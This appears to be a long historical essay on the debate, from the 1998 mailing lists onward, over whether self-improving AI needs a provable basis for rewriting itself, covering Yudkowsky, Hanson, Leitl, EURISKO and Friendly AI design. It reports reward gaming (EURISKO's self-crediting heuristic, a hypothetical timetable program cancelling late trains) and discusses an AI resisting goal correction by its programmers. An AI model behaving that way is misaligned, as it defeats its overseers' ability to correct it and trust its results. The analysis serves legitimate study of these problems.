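# Does advanced AI need a rigorous theory of its own self-modification? The debate from 1998 to 2026

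## The question and the background it needs

A self-improving AI is a program that changes its own code to get better at its work, including the work of changing its code. In the late 1990s, members of several mailing lists for transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities, began to argue about what such a program would need. Researchers at institutes and universities later took up the argument, and some expressed parts of it mathematically.

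Much of the debate concerns how to decide whether an AI should install a replacement it has written for part of its own code. If the AI's makers decide, they have to understand code they did not write. If the AI decides, it is judging a change to itself, and a flaw in its judgment may pass into the next version, which will judge the change after that.

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) describes two broad ways for an AI to find a good change to its own program. It can search through possible programs until it finds one that it can prove is better. This will succeed if a better program exists, but it takes far too much computation to be practical. Or the AI can design a replacement and test it, as an engineer does. Unlike a proof, which covers every case that meets its assumptions, a test covers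 only the cases that someone thought to run. Yampolskiy also cites Nivel and Thórisson, who insist on experiment because they think nothing else is tractable.

### Three claims

Some writers wanted more than tests. They asked for a rigorous basis for self-modification, meaning a way of judging changes whose reliability someone can demonstrate beforehand, with mathematical proof as the model. They had several reasons for wanting it, and the debate often ran together three different claims:

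1. The capability claim: AI cannot become far more capable without a rigorous basis for self-modification.
2. The stability claim: without such a basis, an AI will not keep its goals as it changes.
3. The understanding claim: without such a basis, the builders of an AI cannot know what they have made.

A proof that a change is good in every respect would serve all three purposes, which is probably why people seldom kept the claims apart. But any one of the claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, a program that draws up a railway's timetables might aim to keep passengers' delays low and rewrite its own planning code by trial and error. It would make a change, run the new version on last year's traffic, and keep the change if the score went up.

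The capability claim can hold when the others don't. Suppose that after a few rounds of rewriting, almost every change breaks something, and the program never gets much better than it was at the start. Its goal is stored in a separate file that no change touches, and its code stays short enough for the engineers to read.

Suppose the program improves enormously, but the score leaves out cancelled trains. The goal in the code shifts over successive versions from sparing passengers delay to raising the score, and the program cancels any train running late. The engineers have good tools for inspecting the code and can see exactly what is happening. In this case, only the stability claim holds.

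The program might instead improve enormously and keep its original goal through a thousand versions, while its code becomes too tangled for anyone to read. The engineers then have an excellent timetable program but cannot tell whether it will behave differently next winter. Only the understanding claim applies in this case.

Evidence about one claim may therefore have no bearing on the others. If someone builds a very capable AI by trial and error alone, the capability claim is false, but we still won't know whether that AI has kept its goals.

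### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

The argument took shape on the Extropians list, an email forum run by the Extropy Institute, whose own notice dates the list to 1991. According to Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the institute in 1992. More also wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, thinks the list may have mattered more than anything else the institute did. He says the quality of postings on such lists varied, "putting it mildly", but judges the best of them well ahead of anything in print on future technologies. The thoughtful regulars he names from those years include Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden; Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer;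 Alexander Chislenko, a writer on technology; and Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, did the most to bring attention to self-modification. On 7 September 1998, aged 18, he announced a long document called "Coding a Transhuman AI" to the Extropians list. The announcement, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), describes the text as about half complete and offers several alternative titles, including "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences". Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson later disagreed for years about how quickly a self-improving AI could surpass everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects exchanges between them.

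Some subscribers found the Extropians list frustrating. *LIST: Singularitarians*, which announced a new forum in 1999, gives three recurring complaints: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody present with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. Yudkowsky controlled the new list. Another list, SL4, opened in February 2000 and became a main venue for the debate. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's scale of how startling an idea about the future is. A former subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from the Extropians list and that its big subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do the whole range of intellectual work. SL4 had moderators, and Yudkowsky (2002) described it in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced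 topics over repeating the basics.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence grew out of the same circle. It was named after the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will at some point radically change the world in a very short time. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the website Timelines. Its first stated mission was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was the institute's term for an AI whose goals are good for people and stay so as it changes itself. Yudkowsky described what that would require in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, became the institute's director of research in 2007 and led its work on OpenCog, an open project to build a general AI, before stepping down in 2010.

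In the later mission statements that Timelines collects, the institute aimed from 2007 to develop AI that was "safe, stable and self-modifying", and from 2010 to develop the theory of such AI and build a research community around it. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and that April it announced a turn towards mathematical research. Yudkowsky's own interest by then was close to the stability claim. Edge's biographical note, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, lists a theory of agents that "retain stable preferences while rewriting their source code" as one of his main concerns.

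### Seed AI and the intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky called this kind of system a seed AI. In a list message of November 1999, *Re: seed AI*, he wrote that he had invented the term, and he defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Rob Harris, another subscriber, had taken the phrase for a flashy name for artificial life, and had asked how anyone was going to make a program "understand". Yudkowsky answered with a link to a section of his own design document. Harris's question was fair, because a random mutation can rewrite code without any grasp of what the code does, so the definition depends mostly on what "understand" means. The entry on seed AI at LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, adds that the program would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach or pass the human level over many rounds of rewriting.

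Many programs change their own code, but the changes don't always improve them. Yampolskiy points out that some computer viruses rewrite themselves only to escape detection. Other programs improve themselves using a fixed procedure. The next section calls this weak self-improvement, as opposed to strong self-improvement, where the procedure improves too. In recursive self-improvement, the improved system makes the next improvement.

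The idea predates the mailing lists, and the British statistician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

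To get from better AI to an intelligence explosion, the argument needs a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers made explicit. In Yampolskiy's summary, Chalmers argues that if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, and if gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design, then enough generations will lead to superintelligence. With a gain of 10 percent each time, fifty generations multiply capability more than a hundredfold. But gains can also shrink. Yampolskiy gives the example of applying a program that speeds up other programs to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, they would total about 24 percent, however many passes the program made. J. S. Hall raised a related doubt. Even if people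 can build a mind equal to their own, and that mind can build another equal, it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit.

Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and would need teaching much as a child does. He expected its designers to find the right settings by "successive approximation", mixing speculation, theory and experiment, and to be able to explain its behaviour only in part. He did not expect them to start from a theory of self-modification, so he would presumably have rejected the capability claim, even though he made the best-known early argument for an intelligence explosion.

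Good also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this was no great obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by adding new equipment. His reply leaves open a question that Yampolskiy asks directly: if most of the code changes from one generation to the next, what is the "self" that improves? Yampolskiy suggests treating each rewrite as creating a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. On this view, the goals must stay the same, and one needs an exact way to write them down.

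### Goals as numbers

Outcomes are usually compared with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. For the timetable program, the number could be the hours of passenger delay that a change saves each day. The program cannot be sure what a change will do, so it calculates the change's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results.

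Suppose a program is considering a rewrite of its own code that has a 90% chance of saving 100 hours a day and a 10% chance of hiding a fault that wastes 500 hours. The rewrite's expected utility is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. Leaving the code alone has an expected utility of 0, so the program installs the rewrite. If the fault would waste 2,000 hours, the rewrite's expected utility is 90 − 200 = −110, and the program keeps its old code.

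Good mentions the principle that a rational agent maximises expected utility, but adds that the agent must also allow for the cost of handling information, "including theorizing". Proving something also takes time, so a program that spent a year proving that a rewrite saves one second would do badly by its own measure of utility.

Self-modification causes two problems for this scheme. First, the probabilities come from the code under review, so a program that misjudges its own reliability will also misjudge its rewrites. Second, a rewrite may alter the utility function. The program scores such a change with its current function, and by that function a successor with a different goal will usually do worse. The seed AI entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, once contained a hopeful argument based on this fact, which its editors later deleted. It claimed that an AI with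 a friendly goal and enough predictive power would stay safe indefinitely, because it would not make a change that it expected to alter its goal. The argument depends on accurate prediction, because a program that refuses to change its goal on purpose can still damage it by accident while improving something else.

### What a machine can check

Proof offers a way to be certain in advance of what a change will do, at least where the effect can be put into exact terms. A formal system is a set of axioms, or starting statements, together with rules for deriving further statements, all of them so precise that a machine can check every proof. Here is a small one for addition, in which S(n) stands for the number after n:

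- Axiom A: x + 0 = x.
- Axiom B: x + S(y) = S(x + y).
- Substitution: equals may replace equals.
- Induction: if a statement holds for 0, and if its holding for any y implies that it holds for S(y), then it holds for every number.

Suppose that the timetable program contains a routine that computes 0 + n, and that a proposed rewrite simply returns n. The rewrite saves a step. Is it safe for every n? Axiom A does not settle the matter, because there the zero stands on the other side of the plus sign. The proof takes five lines:

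1. 0 + 0 = 0, by axiom A with 0 for x.
2. Assume that 0 + y = y.
3. 0 + S(y) = S(0 + y), by axiom B with 0 for x.
4. 0 + S(y) = S(y), by substituting line 2 into line 3.
5. 0 + n = n for every n, by induction from line 1 and lines 2 to 4.

A proof verifier is the part of a system that checks whether a proposed proof is valid. It works mechanically, comparing each line with the axiom or rule that the line cites, and accepts the proof only if every line fits. If line 3 had cited axiom A, the verifier would have rejected the proof, because axiom A applies only when the second number is 0. Testing the old and new routines on the first million numbers would have shown that they agree on those numbers, but would not have guaranteed that they agree on the next one.

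Finding a proof can be very hard, but a short program that people can read is enough to check one. This is much of the appeal of proof for self-modifying AI. A small verifier can check the proof for each proposed change before the change is made to the running code, however large and obscure the part of the AI that proposes changes becomes.

The verifier checks only that a proof follows the rules. The conclusion is guaranteed to be true only if the formal system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If the axiom 0 = S(0) were added to the system above, the verifier would work as before but accept proofs that 0 equals 1, that 1 equals 2, and that a timetable with 2,000 hours of delay has none. Even a sound system can prove a badly chosen statement. For example, if the records leave out passengers whose trains are cancelled, a proof that new code reduces recorded delay doesn't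 show that the code helps those passengers.

An AI that replaces itself has a further difficulty with soundness. If the new version will act on whatever it proves, the old version has to trust those proofs before it hands over control. If both versions use the same formal system, the old version has to trust proofs made in its own system. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, sharply limits a formal system's ability to prove that such trust is justified.

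## 1998–2002: Should a self-improving AI be designed or evolved?

The first arguments about seed AI were about where an AI's ability to rewrite itself would come from, and proof played almost no part in them. Yudkowsky thought people could design that ability by working out which parts it needed and building them. Eugene Leitl, writing on the Extropians list, thought only evolution could produce it. Robin Hanson doubted that a single AI improving itself would find enough easy gains to get far ahead of everyone else.

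### An AI that sees code

The 1998 version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" divided the AI into specialised parts, which Yudkowsky's table of contents calls domain modules, or "domdules". In a mailing list message of July 1999, Yudkowsky mentions modules for analysing causes, for combining parts into designs, for storing rules of thumb, and for code itself.

The idea came from David Marr's research on vision, which modelled sight as an ordered series of steps that extract higher and higher features from an image, starting with pixels and ending with solid objects. Yudkowsky credited Marr with inventing domain modules, and wanted one that would process programs in the same way. He called it a codic cortex, by analogy with the brain's visual cortex. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) compares human programmers to people trying to learn geometry without a visual cortex. Programmers have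 to reason their way to facts about code that an AI with a codic cortex would perceive directly.

*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) uses the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A person reads the program line by line, works out what each line does, and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. In a longer program, the person loses track and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do. A codic cortex, a module of the AI, would take in all the code at once, as far as memory allowed. One design would run each line on about a hundred well-chosen inputs and a thousand random ones and record the results. The module would pick out small features from these records, such as a line that uses a memory address without checking that it is valid, and then larger ones, such as how cleanly the program divides into parts. The rest of the AI would have to form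 the concept of tic-tac-toe from these features before it could imagine new code to fit the concept.

This method tests code and includes nothing like a proof verifier. At this stage, Yudkowsky wanted rigour in the builders' plan. In June 2000 he wrote that the whole point of working from the top down was for programmers to "know what we're doing" with each line they wrote. He left open which layers of the mind they would write and which the AI would learn.

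Version 2.0a, about 180 kilobytes long, appeared in May 2000, and Yudkowsky announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived." One subscriber replied that Yudkowsky had not found the one simple thing that makes AI possible, but if anything the many hard things. The subscriber added that Yudkowsky might only be claiming that transhuman AI would be easy once somebody had coded an AI by hand. The first goals in Yudkowsky (2001), *Milestones for GISAI*, partly support this reading. The parts should first work separately and then together produce a single "choreographed" thought, for which the programmers would arrange every step beforehand.

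### EURISKO

Yudkowsky did have a working program to cite. *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, described a system that searched for new heuristics, or rules of thumb. Its predecessor, AM, had explored mathematics by making small changes to short pieces of Lisp code that each defined a mathematical concept. Many of the changes produced useful new concepts. Lenat assumed that the same method would work on heuristics, but he found that the altered heuristics were almost always useless, and often worse than useless.

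Lenat traced the difference to the language. Lisp has deep ties to mathematics, so small changes to a Lisp definition tend to be mathematically meaningful, but it has no such ties to heuristics. He therefore devised a new language that spread each heuristic across dozens of labelled "slots" for its conditions, actions, estimated worth and so on. A small change to a slot then usually produced a rule that made sense. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, draws the general lesson that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its representations and their meaning.

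EURISKO stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could apply one heuristic to another. Emlyn O'Regan, a subscriber, thought that code optimising its own ability to optimise code sounded "circular and empty". Yudkowsky cited EURISKO in reply and said that the idea sounds empty only when described as one abstract task. Applying the rule "examine nearby cases" to the rule "investigate extreme cases" produces a third rule, "investigate cases close to extremes", which is specific enough to try on a real problem.

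The program's best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, by the journalist George Johnson for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, describes a cycle of designing ships, simulating battles, analysing the results and adjusting the fleet. The battles showed, for instance, how easily armour could protect a ship from energy guns. EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 tournament easily, though Johnson notes that Lenat gave it some help. LessWrong's entry adds that Lenat left the program running at night and sometimes removed errors or unpromising heuristics in the morning. Lenat therefore made some of the decisions about which changes to keep.

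EURISKO had much less success improving its own machinery. Lenat also wanted it to improve its control loop, which picks a topic, then a task, then a rule, so he stored the loop in a form the program could edit. Lenat reports that such edits had "always resulted in bugs", and he blames the program's poor grasp of programming, among other things. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that a seed AI must understand code. It also means that EURISKO, his model for a seed AI, had failed at the most important part of the job.

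EURISKO's scoring also caused trouble. One of the first heuristics the program created rose almost to the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not see why. The heuristic was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. This raised its score without making the program any better at discovery.

Lenat became convinced that such programs lacked knowledge. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Lenat (1995) recalls that they thought they had little chance of success but saw no alternative. They planned to enter enough knowledge that the system could then gather more by reading and machine learning.

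### A few large insights or many small ones

In September 1998, Hanson used Lenat's change of mind as part of his case against Yudkowsky. The exchange began with Yudkowsky's *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), a reply to Max More, who was sure human-level AI would come but doubted it would immediately lead to something far more intelligent.

Yudkowsky's answer related three quantities. Power is the available computing hardware, efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets out of that hardware, and intelligence is the result. A more intelligent AI can optimise its code better, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence. If the gains shrink fast enough, the AI gets stuck at what he called a bottleneck. If each gain makes possible another at least as large, the process continues. He guessed that the last serious bottleneck would be understanding program architecture, since an AI without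 that understanding could only tune the abilities it already had. He cited EURISKO, which could not program new domains for itself, as a precedent. Once an AI got past that bottleneck, he thought, it would quickly pass the human level.

Hanson asked what these conclusions rested on, if not on comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. He drew three lessons from humanity's long record of self-improvement. First, smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they have usually made the easy ones already. Second, growth is social, with the whole world economy improving together. Third, easy, large improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from accumulating small ones. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of large improvements.

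Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work." He thought the human record was the wrong comparison because evolution optimised humans from outside, whereas a seed AI would optimise itself. He also read the record differently, seeing stability broken by sudden leaps over long periods, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, and "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures" in AI.

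Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since that is plainly false, he concluded, expertise must consist largely of small insights that take years to collect. Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, had reached the same view, so Hanson found it odd to count the program as a big win and ignore what Lenat had learned from it.

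Yudkowsky wrote the page, or at least five lines of it. The entry for neural networks says to capture a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. The entry for EURISKO says that heuristics that apply to any domain can also apply to heuristics, and so improve themselves. Yudkowsky wrote "Lenat's wrong" about EURISKO's author, arguing that he had succeeded with one big insight and then got nowhere with many small ones in Cyc.

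The five lines don't settle much. Yudkowsky compared them to general relativity, whose central idea can be written in two sentences but takes years to understand. This is a fair objection to Hanson's test, because a short insight can still be hard to use. But if using it takes years of study, an AI would need whatever people learn in those years, which Hanson could call a store of small insights. EURISKO's history fits both accounts. The slot language was a large insight that rescued the project, and Lenat arrived at the finished design by accumulating and testing ideas over six years.

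They also disagreed about selection. Hanson expected AIs to evolve as people have, because something will code for their structure and some structures will get copied more than others. Yudkowsky replied that an AI which neither reproduces nor mutates randomly is not evolving in the technical sense. Each was right about the case he had in mind, Hanson about a population of AIs and Yudkowsky about a single one. A program that redesigns itself alone in a laboratory undergoes no selection, but if thousands of companies run AIs and copy the ones that do well, selection acts on the population even if an engineer designed every change.

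### Yudkowsky's equation

Yudkowsky used the equation y' = P(y) to explain why he rejected Hanson's comparisons. In it, y is the AI's level, y' is how fast that level is rising, and P gives the speed for each level. He argued that the speed of improvement in human history depended on something outside the thing being improved, such as evolution, whereas in a seed AI it would depend on the AI's own level.

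Everything then turns on what P is. Suppose the AI starts at y = 1 at time 0.

- If P(y) = 1, a better AI improves no faster than a worse one. The level rises by 1 in each unit of time, so y = 1 + t.
- If P(y) = y, an AI twice as good improves twice as fast. The solution is exponential growth, y = eᵗ, where e is about 2.718.
- If P(y) = y², an AI twice as good improves four times as fast. Dividing both sides by y² and integrating gives −1/y = t − 1, so y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

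| Time | y' = 1 | y' = y | y' = y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

All three rules give a speed of 1 at the start and similar speeds halfway through, so someone watching the AI at the halfway stage would have trouble telling which rule it was following. P can also fall to zero at some level, and the AI then stops there, as More suspected it might. The equation is therefore compatible with every position in the debate, including Hanson's, since P rises slowly or falls if the easy improvements are made first.

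Yudkowsky said that the equation only exposed the flaws in other people's analogies, and that he would bet all his worldly possessions against the AI following it. He based his forecast, part of which he labeled "guesses", on his mental model of the seed AI. Hanson had asked for evidence that P would be steep, but Yudkowsky could offer only a design that nobody had built.

### Leitl's case for evolution

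Leitl agreed with Yudkowsky that AI could improve itself explosively, but disagreed about how such an AI would be created. In September 1999, Leitl wrote that human-coded AI "will never become relevant". He thought people could set the conditions for intelligence to emerge, but would never write all of it by hand.

His main argument was that intelligence can come from something that does not understand intelligence. People think without knowing the physics of their own thoughts, and evolution produced people without understanding anything. He argued that if a program that can evolve has a good enough start and competes with others at great speed, the details of its starting point will stop mattering.

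Leitl added to this in May 2000, in response to "Coding a Transhuman AI" 2.0a, which he had not yet read. He argued that, apart from human intelligence, evolution applied to descriptions of programs was the only general method known to work for producing intelligent programs. He thought copying the brain's design would be slow, because the brain comes without a manual and did not evolve to be easy for its owner to understand. He pointed to experiments in which evolution had wired up reconfigurable chips to solve small tasks with far more compact circuits than a human designer would use, but conceded that this had not yet scaled up to very complex tasks.

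Evolving programs runs into the problem Lenat had met with heuristics. Change a few random bytes of machine code and the program will most likely crash. Leitl's first step was to evolve better ways of making changes. A mutation function is a program that alters other programs, and he proposed roughly this procedure:

1. Make a population of mutation functions in machine code.
2. Let them alter one another.
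3. Run the results in a simulated computer, where a crash can do no damage, and throw out any that reach outside their memory or use up their time.
4. Repeat with the survivors.

Leitl hoped to find a "magic" mutation function whose changes usually leave a working program. Evolution could then proceed in small steps, which he insisted was very important. The search for such a function would have to start over for each new kind of hardware or program.

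Step 3 of Leitl's procedure removes only the programs that obviously fail, so a mutation function that changes nothing would survive it. The procedure also needs a test that rewards useful changes, and Leitl's message doesn't supply one. Lenat had got small changes to make sense by inventing a better language, partly through design and partly, he said, through evolution. His experience suggests that people can do more of this work than Leitl allowed.

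Leitl's fullest plan, from October 2000, had two stages. The first would use existing computers to search for a general way of making machines act intelligently, with neuroscience as a guide. Leitl imagined simulated creatures with sensors, motors and a large network of simple units in between. A genome would control how the network grew and how its connections changed. The genome would also encode the mutation function, so that which genes mutated, when and how often could evolve too. In the second stage, the resulting entities would improve their own hardware and software together.

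All this needed a great deal of computing power. Leitl sketched a machine built from a thousand signal-processing chips, which would hold about a billion simple cells and update them perhaps a hundred times a second. Yudkowsky had raised the problem of computing power two years earlier, in his reply to Hanson. He was willing to use evolution inside the AI for small components, which a computer can breed in large numbers. But he did not think it plausible that anyone could run "a thousand evolving seed AIs" before they could build one that improved itself. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold increase takes about fifteen years, so designers would have a machine big enough for one seed AI fifteen years before anyone could run a thousand.

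The argument has force against evolving whole minds, but less against evolving mutation functions, which can be tiny. It also assumes that designers would know what to do with their one machine, which Leitl denied. Goertzel, who did not oppose learning systems, was if anything more critical of evolution. In *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (2002), he says that genetic programming, the standard way of evolving programs, takes days on moderately complex problems, and that "millennia might be an optimistic estimate" for steering a real system towards complex goals.

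Leitl and Yudkowsky argued mostly about the capability claim, in a looser form than the one about proof. Yudkowsky held that an AI would not make much progress unless its builders, and later the AI itself, understood how it worked, while Leitl thought neither needed to. Hanson's objections also concerned capability, since he asked how fast any such AI could improve.

Leitl agreed that evolution writes opaque code. Hanson had drawn a similar distinction in August 1998, "Cars vs. Cows", between systems that people design and understand from the ground up and evolved ones that they merely adapt. Leitl did not see opacity as an obstacle to building AI, but he didn't think the result would be safe. He called self-improving AI "a very dangerous thing to build indeed" and wanted the second stage of his plan done "very, very carefully", but he gave no method for being careful with a system that nobody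 could read.

The stability claim hardly came up in these exchanges. Yudkowsky addressed it separately in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, and in February 2002 Leitl questioned whether an AI could keep serving interests encoded in its seed as the seed grew larger and more complex. The same question applies to an evolved AI, and Leitl did not answer it in his own proposals.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

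Later that month, participants in an SL4 thread tried to classify the kinds of self-modification. In *New Novamente team members sought*, Goertzel (2002) describes Novamente, which he was then developing, as a future seed AI that could set off a very rapid rise in intelligence. In the thread, he distinguished three grades of self-modification by comparison with a brain. An ordinary brain has fixed low-level learning rules but learns new ways of learning on top of them. A more flexible brain could add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct. The most flexible could rebuild itself molecule by molecule and replace its neurons with something else.

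Yudkowsky matched the ordinary brain with what he called weak self-improvement and the other two with strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an already powerful process works on a growing store of material without becoming more powerful itself. His examples are human culture and human evolution. In culture, each generation knows more, and existing knowledge makes new knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains doing the learning stay the same. In evolution, genetic complexity accumulated while evolution kept working in the same basic way. In strong self-improvement, the process that makes the improvements also improves.

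He concluded that the roughly exponential growth of both his weak examples is little evidence of how a strong process would grow. A strong process might grow more slowly than an exponential at first and faster later. This weakens Hanson's appeal to human history and, equally, any use of the Cro-Magnons to predict a sudden leap, as Yudkowsky had tried to do in 1998.

This distinction does not match the one between design and evolution. Leitl's creatures would be improving strongly, because their mutation function evolves along with everything else, but they would not understand anything. EURISKO falls in between, since it improved the heuristics that found new heuristics but could not safely modify its own control loop.

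Christian Szegedy, writing from the University of Bonn, doubted that Goertzel's grades differed in principle. He argued that almost any reasonably complex system can compute whatever any other can, so the grades could differ only in efficiency. To show that one system is more efficient, somebody would have to choose a task and prove that the other cannot do it quickly, and such proofs are extremely hard to find. Goertzel had talked of formalising the grades mathematically, but in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, which followed in March, he kept the definitions informal. He admitted that he could not say how replacing a system's basic components differed in kind from changing the way it thinks, since the difference seemed to be mainly one of extent.

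Goertzel's practical plan was more modest than his top grade. Novamente would begin by rewriting schemas, the small programs that controlled its thinking, and would leave its underlying C++ code alone. The first version would run schemas about a hundred times slower than equivalent C++. Goertzel hoped to reduce the slowdown to a factor of ten, and thought it was acceptable because it kept the system's complexity manageable. Leitl objected that self-improvement needs more computing power to get started, so nobody should sacrifice any of it.

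Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, sided with Goertzel. Atkins argued that people and AIs should redesign programs in a clear high-level language, which an automatic process could later translate into fast code. That process would have to preserve the program's important invariants, the properties that must still hold after every change, and Atkins asked in passing how anyone would mark them. Atkins thought most software could be made ten times better without much special knowledge, but that people leave it as it is partly because they don't want to risk breaking it or have to prove that they haven't.

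## 2001–2004: Keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself

Yudkowsky cared most about keeping the AI's goal fixed as it rewrote itself. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he assumed that a seed AI might quickly become far more intelligent than people, and asked what would keep it friendly then. This moved the argument from the capability claim to the stability claim. He now cited EURISKO as a program that had subverted its own goals, and called this "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI".

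EURISKO's rules could edit all of its code, including any safeguard against rules taking credit for other rules' discoveries. Lenat eventually fixed this with a small block of code that the rest of the program could not change. Yudkowsky expected this to work for a young AI too, but not in the long run, because a mature seed AI could alter anything in its own memory and would at some point need to improve its goal system.

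Yudkowsky wanted safeguards that the AI would restore if someone removed them. A seed AI would do this with a fast sorting routine. If a programmer replaces the routine with a slower one, the AI will switch it back, and if the programmer deletes it, the AI will eventually reinvent it. A feature that the AI sees no reason for will sooner or later disappear as dead code, so Yudkowsky dismissed built-in prohibitions such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. But goals are harder to protect than sorting routines. The AI restores the routine because fast sorting serves its goal, and if an error damages the goal itself, the AI may have no reason to repair it.

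Yudkowsky thought that an evolved AI of the kind Leitl wanted probably wouldn't keep its goals. Suppose programmers make many copies of an AI, mutate them at random, and keep the ones that play the best chess. Traits that don't help the AI win will gradually disappear, including any concern for people, because nobody checks in advance what each mutation will break. Yudkowsky accepted that a friendly AI could screen the mutations itself and keep old versions for comparison, but he still considered evolution much less safe than deliberate redesign.

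### Goals that can be mistaken

An AI that protects its goals will also protect any mistakes its programmers made in them. Suppose it has three goals, and the programmers decide that one is bad and try to delete it. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three goals if it refuses the change, and only two if it agrees. It should therefore refuse, judging by its present goals.

Yudkowsky's remedy was for the AI to treat its stated goals as evidence about the right ones, which he called external reference semantics. He compared three ways in which an AI might understand the goal of being Friendly:

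- It tries to achieve whatever its memory holds under "Friendliness". It can then succeed by storing something easier there.
- It tries to achieve a fixed description, such as fulfilling people's requests and not overriding their wishes. It won't tamper with the description, but it will resist programmers who want to correct it.
- It tries to achieve something outside itself that the description only approximates. Editing the description would not change that thing, so the AI gains nothing by tampering, and it has a reason to listen to anyone who knows more.

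On the last version, the programmers' statements are evidence, which the AI can weigh with ordinary probability theory. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI is 90% sure that an action X is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible cases and sorts them by what the programmer says:

| | "X is Friendly" | "X is unFriendly" | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

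If the programmer says that X is Friendly, only the first column remains possible, and the AI's confidence rises to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86%. If the programmer says that X is unFriendly, the AI becomes 99.90% sure that it is. If the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises slightly, to 95.24%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad.

Uncertainty also gives the AI a reason to stay open to correction. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, Yudkowsky puts the plan's chance of being Friendly at 81% (0.9 × 0.9). The AI can improve on this by learning more about Friendliness, so it should avoid anything that would stop the programmers from telling it more.

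All this depends on the AI believing that its programmers are good judges of Friendliness, and at first it believes this only because they said so. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular. If the AI came to believe there was a 0.2% chance that bias had made its programmers overstate everything, nothing they typed could raise its confidence in their statements above 99.8%. A deliberate lie would do more harm, since an AI that caught its programmers lying about something basic might doubt everything they had given it, including its source code.

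### From statements to reasons to code

An AI that has only its programmers' statements has no guidance in a case they didn't cover. Yudkowsky imagined a traffic controller whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, that each of several thousand vehicles should travel at 40 miles an hour. A falling refrigerator hits the programmers before they get to vehicle 4,145. The AI can still make a sensible guess about that vehicle's speed if it supposes that the earlier statements had a common cause in the programmers' minds.

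Shaper/anchor semantics, the next part of the design, has the AI look for such causes. A shaper is anything that helps to produce a moral judgement, such as the belief that all people count equally. Most of us would immediately reject a proposal to give half weight to requests from people whose surnames end in "p", and an AI that knew why could reject the same proposal about "q" without asking. If a judgement rested on a factual error, the AI could also keep the moral principle, replace the false belief and work out the conclusion again. An anchor is a judgement that the programmers hold without being sure of all their reasons. It prompts the AI to find the missing reasons by questioning the programmers or studying how people think.

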